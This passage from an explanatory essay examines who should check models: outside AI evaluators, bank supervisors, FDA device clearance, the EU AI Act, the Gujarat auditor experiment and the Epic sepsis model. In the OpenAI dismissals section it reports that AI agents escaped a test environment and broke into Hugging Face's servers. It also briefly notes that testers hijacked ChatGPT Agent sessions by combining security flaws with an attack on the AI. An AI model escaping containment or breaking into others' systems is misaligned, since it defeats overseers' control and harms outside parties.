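Outsiders are also short of time. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the November assessment for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. The invented bank spends 12 weeks a year on each of its most important credit models, so METR had a little more than twice that effort to study research across a whole company while its models were changing quickly. If every frontier developer wanted the same depth of review every quarter, METR would need several times the staff. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and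 the consultancy Accenture, and has held early discussions with others. More reviewers would help only if they had the skills. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that reviewers need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

Companies have good reasons to worry about sharing secrets with outside reviewers. A description of how a lab trains its models could save a competitor months, and some details could help criminals. Each reviewer is also another place from which someone could steal this information. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up its credits. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody reached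 sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

Secrecy also makes a review less useful. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She points out that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring the danger. When experts disagree on how to judge a model, a reviewer's verdict depends heavily on personal judgment, so readers need the evidence to form their own.

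Publishing the evidence would also let companies copy each other's safety methods, bring in scientists who do not profit from faster progress, and expose evaluators who are too friendly with the companies they review. The last point answers part of Gyges's complaint, because a reviewer's personal ties matter less when readers can check the reviewer's work. But the November assessment suggests that the evidence a reviewer finds most informative may be what a company least wants its rivals to read. As a compromise, a second outside group, bound by the same secrecy, could examine the redacted evidence and state whether it reached the same conclusion, which would give readers two independent judgments but still not the data.

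### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also need employees who will talk to them. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

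The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports both sides' versions. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details.

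According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. The company has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

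Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right, because OpenAI considers the details that would settle the question sensitive. An employee with a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator can still send a document that the evaluator should not have, and a company can use a real but minor breach as a pretext.

The effect on outside review depends only partly on the answer. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer at OpenAI who receives a question from METR now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over handling information, and that one of them says contact with METR was the issue. The engineer's safest response is to say less or to ask a lawyer first. In 2025, METR interviewed volunteers to check Anthropic's written answers, but that method would not work well among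 people who reason this way.

A company that wants useful outside review could, with fairly little effort, make employees less afraid of being punished for talking to reviewers. It could tell them in writing what they may share with a named evaluator, appoint someone to answer questions about unclear cases within a day, and promise not to punish anyone who follows that person's advice. The evaluator could then ask employees in private whether they believe the promise.

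## The case for examination by the state

A company can break a promise like that, just as it can cancel an evaluator's access. People who want the state to examine models start from this weakness. A large euro-area bank that refused to open its capital models to the European Central Bank (ECB) could lose permission to use them. No private reviewer can make a comparable threat. A public authority also gains nothing financially if the model succeeds. The ECB and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge fees to the firms they examine, but the firms owe the fees whatever the verdict.

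Officials can also compare estimates from many firms. Suppose ten banks lend to the same airline. Nine put its chance of default within a year at about 1%, and the tenth puts it at 0.3%. The tenth bank's validators have seen the airline pay every bill and have no reason to question the estimate. A supervisor who sees all ten estimates will ask that bank for an explanation. The comparison alone doesn't show which estimate is right, because the nine banks may share an error.

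These advantages matter most where the whole firm can gain from a mistake, as with the models that set a bank's capital.

### Approval, inspection and supervision of validators

State examination takes three forms, and many authorities combine them:

| Form | What officials examine | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | A new model, mostly from evidence the firm supplies | FDA clearance of medical devices | The model may perform differently in use |
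| Inspection in use | An existing model, with the firm's data and staff | The ECB's investigations of capital models | A fault may do harm for years before inspectors arrive |
| Supervision of validators | The firm's validation team and some of its reports | US supervision of most bank models | Officials may mistake tidy reports for rigorous reviews |

The forms of state examination differ greatly in how many staff the state needs. The hypothetical bank with 200 models needs 600 weeks of validators' time a year. If a country had 50 such banks and officials did all the validation, the state would need about 680 validators. If the banks did the validation and officials repeated one review in twenty, the state would need about 34. Supervising the banks' validators therefore requires the fewest officials, but it works only if officials actually repeat some of the reviews.

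### The ECB's review of capital models

EU law lets a bank calculate its capital requirements with its own models if its supervisor approves them. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, critics complained that banks' models produced different results for similar risks. In 2016 the ECB began a project to re-examine models that it or national supervisors had approved. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) is the fullest public evidence of what state examiners find in models that banks have also validated.

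Between 2017 and 2019, inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks. Of these, 161 covered credit models, 31 covered models of losses from market prices, and 8 covered models of losses from the failure of a trading partner. An investigation took about 30 weeks on average, including about 14 at the bank. Inspectors used standard data requests and tests, interviewed staff and wrote a report. ECB staff and, usually, a national authority that had not taken part then checked the report, so that similar faults would receive similar grades.

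The project produced more than 5,800 findings. The ECB put about 30% of them in the top two of its four severity grades. Few investigations of credit models ended without a severe finding:

| Type of model | Subject of the finding | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to consumers and small firms | Chance of default | 67% |
| Loans to consumers and small firms | Loss after a default | 95% |
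| Loans to larger firms and banks, and specialised lending | Chance of default and loss after a default | 96% |
| Market prices | Main measures of possible losses | About 60% |
| Failure of a trading partner | Validation and governance | About 60% |

In several investigations, inspectors found that banks had miscalculated long-run default risk. A bank is supposed to average its yearly default rates, but some banks instead divided total defaults by the sum of the yearly borrower counts. This method gives more weight to years with more borrowers, which are often good years because banks lend more in a boom. In the ECB's hypothetical example, a portfolio grows from 500 borrowers, of whom 5% default in the first year, to 2,400 borrowers, of whom 2.3% default in the seventh. The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%, while the incorrect method gives 280 / 10,300 = 2.7%. A validator who trained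 in the department that made this error might see nothing wrong with the calculation.

The ECB also used questionnaires and short visits to assess how 55 banks organised their credit modelling. It recorded 45 breaches of binding rules, 14 of them about internal validation, more than any other topic. Banks often lacked suitable tests or pass marks for comparing predictions with outcomes, checking how well models ranked borrowers, and analysing overrides. Some had not made their validators properly independent. At the eight banks that modelled the risk that trading partners would default, developers still did most of the back-testing, and in four cases the ECB thought validators challenged that work too little. It still judged most of the 55 banks' practices adequate under the rules then in force, but not under stricter forthcoming rules.

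The review also raised banks' measured risks. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets scaled by how risky they are, and supervisors set minimum capital as a percentage of them. The ECB estimated that its decisions would add about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models. At the basic minimum of 8%, that would require about €22 billion more capital. The banks' ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.71 percentage points on average.

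Some of the extra capital reflects doubt about banks' estimates, although the ECB (2021) explained the increase in its press release by saying that "the banks held more risks than they previously estimated". Where a bank had too little data to estimate its losses on loans to large companies, the ECB often imposed standard values from the regulations as a minimum, which does not prove that the bank's estimate was too low. The €275 billion also includes changes that banks had asked to make, but it leaves out most of the permanent repairs, whose effect the ECB could not predict, and any improvements that banks made before the inspectors came. It could therefore overstate or understate the banks' errors.

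### What the review shows about internal validation

A model could pass its bank's own validation and still have serious faults. Inspectors recorded an average of 24 findings per investigation of models for consumers and small firms, even though banks were already using these models to set their capital. These findings suggest that large banks' validators need someone to check their work.

It is much less clear that the validators had missed the faults. The ECB does not report how many of the findings the banks' validators had already recorded, and managers may have ignored some that they had. The ECB also chose credit models partly for signs of poor performance, including signs from the banks' own validation. The credit models in the review were therefore probably worse than average, and validators may have helped point the ECB to some of them.

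Some findings also concerned compliance more than accuracy. The ECB accepts that national authorities had interpreted the rules differently, or had given banks little guidance. About 7% of the findings on models for consumers and small firms did not relate to any binding requirement. A bank that had followed its national supervisor's advice for ten years could receive a finding because the ECB read the same law another way.

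The review also cannot separate the effect of the inspectors' independence from the effect of their resources. They came as a team, stayed for about three months and had a standard set of tests. A bank's validation team with the same time and tools might have found many of the same faults. Supervisors had also approved most of these models, so if the findings are evidence against internal validation, they are also evidence against the state's earlier approvals.

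### Clearance of medical devices

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k). According to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the maker has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the evidence may include clinical data "as appropriate". A stricter procedure, premarket approval, requires independent proof that a device is safe and effective.

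Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding on brain scans. A rival can test its own software on stored scans, show that it does as well, and apply for clearance. But if nobody tested whether the first product helped patients, matching it does not show that the second one does. The FDA has limited power to ask for more evidence. When the two products use different technology, the statute, as the FDA quotes it, lets the agency request only information "necessary to making substantial equivalence determinations", and requires it to consider the least burdensome way for the maker to provide it.

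Few AI medical devices authorised by the FDA have a public record of trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025 and linked 34 of them to registered trials. Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The researchers may have missed some trials because they found them mainly through links in the FDA's summaries. They also note that a lack of published evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight was poor, since the agency has monitoring information that it does not publish.

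Two studies have used recalls to test whether devices with weaker evidence are more likely to be faulty. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate found in earlier research on all 510(k) devices.

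The researchers then compared devices while adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If makers recalled 4% of validated devices, for example, they would recall about 10% of the others. The association was even stronger for the type of company, with devices from publicly traded companies having 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because investors press for early launches. Large companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault.

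Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or August 2024. Makers recalled 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical study (7.8%), compared with 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%). They also recalled 13 of the 180 devices (7.2%) for which the public record did not say whether there was a study. The clinical studies can include tests on stored data, so they are a much weaker test than most of the registered trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted.

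The threefold difference shrank greatly once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, their model predicted a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also consistent with no difference. The researchers still count this as a raised risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

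Much of the raw difference may come from hardware. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and only 2.1% of pure software. But the model also adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after launch. If a missing study leads to such problems, and they lead to a recall, this adjustment hides part of the effect.

Both studies drew on the same FDA list, so they are not really independent evidence. The quality of the clinical studies is also largely unknown. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that 13 of the recalled devices had a clinical study, but only 4 of those came with details of its design. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, because a careful maker may recall a device for a fault that a careless one never notices. Together, the studies make it plausible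 that requiring clinical evidence before clearance would prevent some recalls, but they do not establish how many. They also do not compare cleared devices with devices that no official reviewed, so they cannot show how much good clearance itself does.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act (2024) leaves much of the examination to the firms themselves. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including rules on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Before a provider sells such a system or puts it into use, someone has to check that it complies. Who does this depends on the system:

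- For credit scoring, hiring, education and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the provider can choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it must generally use a notified body.
- For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

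A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. It is often a private company, and the provider pays it, so it has some of the same commercial reasons to be lenient as any paid outside reviewer, although the authority can withdraw the designation.

If the invented bank were in the EU, it could declare its own default model compliant. The Act does not require the staff who assess compliance to be separate from the developers. Officials could inspect the model later but would not have to approve it first. For this kind of model, banking supervisors' rules on independent validation are stricter than the Act.

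These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission already has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer still does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, but it cannot refuse an evaluation by the Commission, even if it used an exemption in the EU's code of practice to avoid outside evaluation.

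### Government testing of frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test frontier models, sometimes before release. They can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators seldom have. However, developers have mostly given them access by agreement, and the two bodies have not had much power to compel it.

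State examination can still be useful. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers could take control of the agent's session about half the time by combining these flaws with an attack on the AI itself. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI chose to publicise this success, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if testers found something the company did not want to fix.

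### Too few examiners, and long waits

The state often lacks the experts it needs to use its powers. The ECB admits that even before its review, European supervisors had too few inspectors to deal with banks' requests to approve new and changed models. It completed the 200 investigations only by borrowing staff from other inspections and relying heavily on consultants. The corrections it ordered then led to more requests for approval.

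Consultants may also work for the banks they inspect. The ECB's contracts sensibly required firms to keep their inspection teams separate from other staff, and barred them from related work for a time afterwards. Still, although the largest state examination of models had the ECB's legal authority, it was partly carried out by private firms from the same market that banks use for expertise.

Staff shortages lead to delays. Inspectors finished their work at the banks by the end of 2019, but in April 2021 the ECB was still preparing 55 of its 253 decisions, partly because it had paused the process for six months during the pandemic. Banks then had 12 to 18 months to make more than 40% of the repairs, and longer for about a third. The ECB limited the danger by imposing temporary restrictions or extra capital in 74% of its decisions.

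Approval can delay the correction of a known fault. Suppose validators find that a bank's capital model understates losses on mortgages. If the repair counts as a material change, the bank may have to apply for approval and keep using the old model until the supervisor replies. It can hold extra capital in the meantime, but its staff have less reason to look for faults if every repair means another long application. The FDA lets makers of AI devices have some future changes approved in advance, under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The ECB (2025) has begun reforms to make its supervision, including its investigations of models, more efficient.

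Delay is less of a problem for inspection than for approval, because the firm can use the model while it waits, but customers are exposed to any fault in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to require approval where a fault could do serious and irreversible harm, and to rely on inspection where officials can remedy the harm afterwards.

### Political pressure

Officials do not share in a model's profits, but their governments may want the firms to succeed. A minister who has promised growth from AI has a reason to prefer light examination, and so does a government that hopes to attract AI companies. Governments can act on this preference without intervening in the examination of a particular model. Legislators can limit what examiners may ask for, as with the FDA's "least burdensome" rule, or postpone the requirements, as with the AI Act. In the United States, bank supervisors announced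 in 2026 that they would not criticize banks for departing from their guidance on models. There are reasonable arguments for each of these choices, but each also reduces what examiners can do.

Pressure can also make officials too strict. If the FDA clears a device that harms patients, newspapers will blame the agency. If it delays a device that would have saved the same number of patients, their families will probably never know. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for one more study, even when it isn't worth the wait.

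Some safeguards help limit political influence and national bias. EU treaties forbid the ECB to take instructions from governments. In its review, the ECB used mixed-nationality teams partly because an inspector from another country has less reason to protect a national champion. Publishing the results also helps, although the ECB published only aggregate findings and did not name the banks with the worst models.

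### Leaning on official approval

Official approval can make other people less careful. Suppose 10 of 100 new devices have a serious fault. With no official review, hospitals test every device themselves and catch half of the faulty ones, so 5 reach patients. If officials review the devices first, suppose they catch 4 of the 10. If hospitals keep testing, they catch half of the remaining 6, and only 3 reach patients. But if hospitals treat approval as proof of safety and stop testing, all 6 reach patients, one more than with no official review.

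People seem to rely on FDA clearance in this way. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value young companies more for clearance than for evidence of benefit to patients, that insurers pay for cleared devices whatever the evidence on outcomes, and that other countries often treat clearance as a sufficient reason to adopt a device. A hospital abroad may then use software on patients quite unlike those in the original tests because the FDA found the software equivalent to an older American product.

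Authorities sometimes encourage such trust. The ECB wrote that once banks had dealt with its findings, "there should be no doubt as to the reliability of these models". But its inspectors had concentrated on selected topics and had not examined every credit model, so some doubt would still be reasonable. Validators who read the ECB's statement might well relax, and their managers might ask why the bank still needs so many of them.

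Officials could discourage this by stating prominently what they did not examine. For the brain-scan software, for example, they could write that nobody had tested it on children or measured whether patients recovered better. Lee and colleagues go further and suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The maker would have a reason to keep collecting evidence after launch, and hospitals would know that the approval was provisional.

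## Does independence change what is found and reported?

The case for a separate team, an outside reviewer or a state examiner depends on the belief that a reviewer with less to gain from a model's success will find or report more of its faults. People who put rigour first think independence alone does little. The best experiment on the question comes from pollution control, and much of the theory comes from accounting, where conflicts of interest are an old problem.

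### Finding a fault and reporting it

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of a financial audit as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name this as one of the two most cited definitions. Finding and reporting problems are also the first two steps in effective challenge.

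The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, which mainly weakens reporting. Suppose one audit firm reports 90% of the serious faults it finds and another reports 30%, at the same price. A company that wants a clean report will hire the lenient firm. Even without bribery, the strict firm then loses business until it becomes more lenient or closes. Auditors also find fewer faults, because an auditor who expects to write a favourable report has little reason to spend money on looking for them.

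DeAngelo argued that large audit firms have more reason to be honest than small ones. A firm with 200 clients that hides an accounting breach to please one of them risks its reputation with the other 199, while a firm with two clients risks its reputation with only one. By this argument, specialists in frontier AI have less reason to be honest, since only a handful of companies could hire them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of credit-rating agencies that fit the theory. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charges the companies it rates with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities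 more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. That result is encouraging for banks with separate validation teams, because both teams had the same employer, but the teams may have differed in more than their incentives.

Audits can still be accurate when the client pays for them. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that American auditors' opinions were very accurate, although the US audit regulator had reported deficiencies in 46% of inspections. It estimated that the market lost about 0.025% of its total value per year when companies disclosed serious misstatements. The opinions may be so accurate partly because most accounts are sound before the audit. If 97 of 100 companies have accurate accounts, an auditor who approves all of them without looking is right 97% of the time. American auditors also have a reason to resist a client because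 an oversight body can investigate and fine them.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers divide independence into three parts. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers defines independent checking in an annex to its standard 1012, in the edition that IEEE (2012) published and in later practice:

- Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the problem and choose their own tests, instead of borrowing the developers'.
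- Managerial independence means that someone outside the development project decides what to check and when, and that the checkers can report without the developers' permission.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget.

A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. A consultant whom the developers hire may bring fresh methods but depend on the developers for the next contract. A bank's validator with a separate manager has managerial independence, but may share the developers' training and so repeat their mistakes. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call independence the "most misunderstood" feature of this kind of checking. They also warn that managers under tight deadlines and budgets may cut checking just when large software changes make it more necessary. A separate budget protects against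 that, provided the developers cannot take money from it.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when auditors become managerially and financially independent of the firms they audit. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution.

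The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

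The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
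3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

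Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings within the legal limit, auditors compared with backchecks | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
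| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors put only 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks put 59% over it. The cluster of auditors' readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) suggests that auditors were inventing figures low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining excess of readings just below the limit shows that it did not end them.

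Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because the same firms reported differently when the terms of their work changed. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems. The researchers compared each firm with itself and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The fall was mostly in water pollution and mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Compliance with the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The estimated reduction in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the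 most extreme 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and thought some parts would fail alone. An auditor with a generous fee but no backchecks could still take a side payment. An auditor who faced backchecks but needed the plant's business next year would still gain from a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at random by the state but paid less than the measurements cost would probably skip some of them.

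Accuracy pay started a year after the other reforms, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been drifting down through 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when the new pay began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. This is weaker evidence than the random comparison, because something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers also found tentative signs that after a recent backcheck, auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules, probably because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

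The results therefore support both independence and rigour. Random assignment and central payment made auditors less dependent on the plants, while backchecks and pay for accuracy gave them a reason to do the work properly. Someone who thinks rigour matters most can fairly point out that the reform included a direct test of the auditors' accuracy, which very few model reviewers face.

### How far it applies to models

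The Gujarat experiment shows that outside auditors can be deeply dependent on the company they audit when that company chooses and pays them. A company's statement that an outside firm reviewed its model therefore means little unless readers know how the firm was chosen and paid. The experiment doesn't compare internal reviewers with outsiders, because the auditors came from outside firms under both systems.

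Faults in a model are also harder to recheck than pollution. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney ten days later. The bank's default model predicts events over a year, and two competent validators may disagree about whether a weak segment deserves a severe finding. Backchecks should work better on plain errors, such as a default definition of six missed payments when the policy specifies three, than on judgments about conceptual soundness.

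The benefit of independence also depends on how many faults were going unreported before. In Gujarat, 29 readings in 100 were falsely reported as compliant, so an 80% cut removed about 23 of them. If a bank's validators left only 5 in every 100 faults they found unreported, an 80% cut would add only 4 to those reported. Nobody knows the true figure for banks. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. A truthful report on a model will change much less if no one has comparable power over the model's owner.

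Backchecks would be fairly easy to copy. If the hypothetical bank with 200 models repeated one-fifth of its 600 weeks of validation each year, it would need nearly three more validators.

Frontier AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the reviewers, so that no company would choose or directly pay its own reviewer. Random assignment needs a pool of competent reviewers, though. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, far more than the number of organisations able to examine a frontier model in depth.

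### The sepsis model

The best-known machine-learning case concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software, sold hospitals a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, compared with 0.50 for random ranking.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

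Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, so the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is not simply a measure of the maker's bias. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI). Epic had relied on billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the start of sepsis from the moment a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a doctor had acted.

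The timing of a model's flags can greatly affect how useful they are. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags 70 of them, but 40 of those flags come after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. The model catches 70% of cases if every flag counts, but only 30% if we exclude flags that came too late to give the doctor new information. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input, although an order is a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection. This resembles the leaked collections calls in the default model.

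Patient mix also changes the result. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, according to figures that Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained from the researchers and reported in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The same outside team tested the model at all nine hospitals, so the team's independence cannot explain the spread of 0.18. The gap between Michigan's result and Epic's was similar, at 0.13 to 0.20.

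Patel and colleagues combined 22 outside tests of Epic's models and compared them with the company's own figures:

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Outsiders' combined AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a set period | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | About 0.62 |

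Independent evaluators got lower figures than the developers every time. This is consistent with developers exaggerating their models' performance, but it would also happen if they were honest, because a model usually does best on patients like those it learned from. The gap ranges from almost nothing to about 0.15, and a general habit of exaggeration would not easily explain that variation. Patel and colleagues suggest overfitting, different patients, changes over time and differences in how hospitals set up the software as explanations. They also warn that researchers may not publish some unfavourable tests, in which case the true gaps could be larger.

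### What happened to the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a boosted-tree method, and each hospital can adjust it to local patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic also trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that international experts had agreed on.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had told the researchers in a video meeting that its own tests gave 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits.

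Epic and the outside evaluators now broadly agree, although the evaluators are no less independent than before. This suggests that definitions and local adjustment explain much of the earlier gap between their results. Epic may also have measured more carefully because it expected outsiders to check, much as plants in Gujarat cut their pollution once they expected honest audits. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove that the 2021 study caused the change.

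Epic had some influence on the design of the 2026 test. On its advice, the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood-count result. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The model still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

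In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. The outside researchers had no authority over anyone else's software, so a hospital can read the Michigan study and still keep the old model.

Technical independence was probably the most useful kind the Michigan team had. The team used its own definition of success instead of Epic's, and asked whether the model gave doctors information they did not already have. An internal team at Epic could have asked the same question, but would have had less reason to choose a definition that made the product look worse.

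### New York City's hiring audits

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring and promotion tools for race and gender bias every year. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. Enforcement began in July 2023.

AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* describes the main calculation as each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, with a ratio below 0.80 as the usual warning sign. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. The law requires the employer to publish this ratio but does not set a minimum.

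The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human discretion, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. A company can conclude that its recruiters give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply, and then it does not have to get an audit. Applicants cannot see how much weight the recruiters gave the score.

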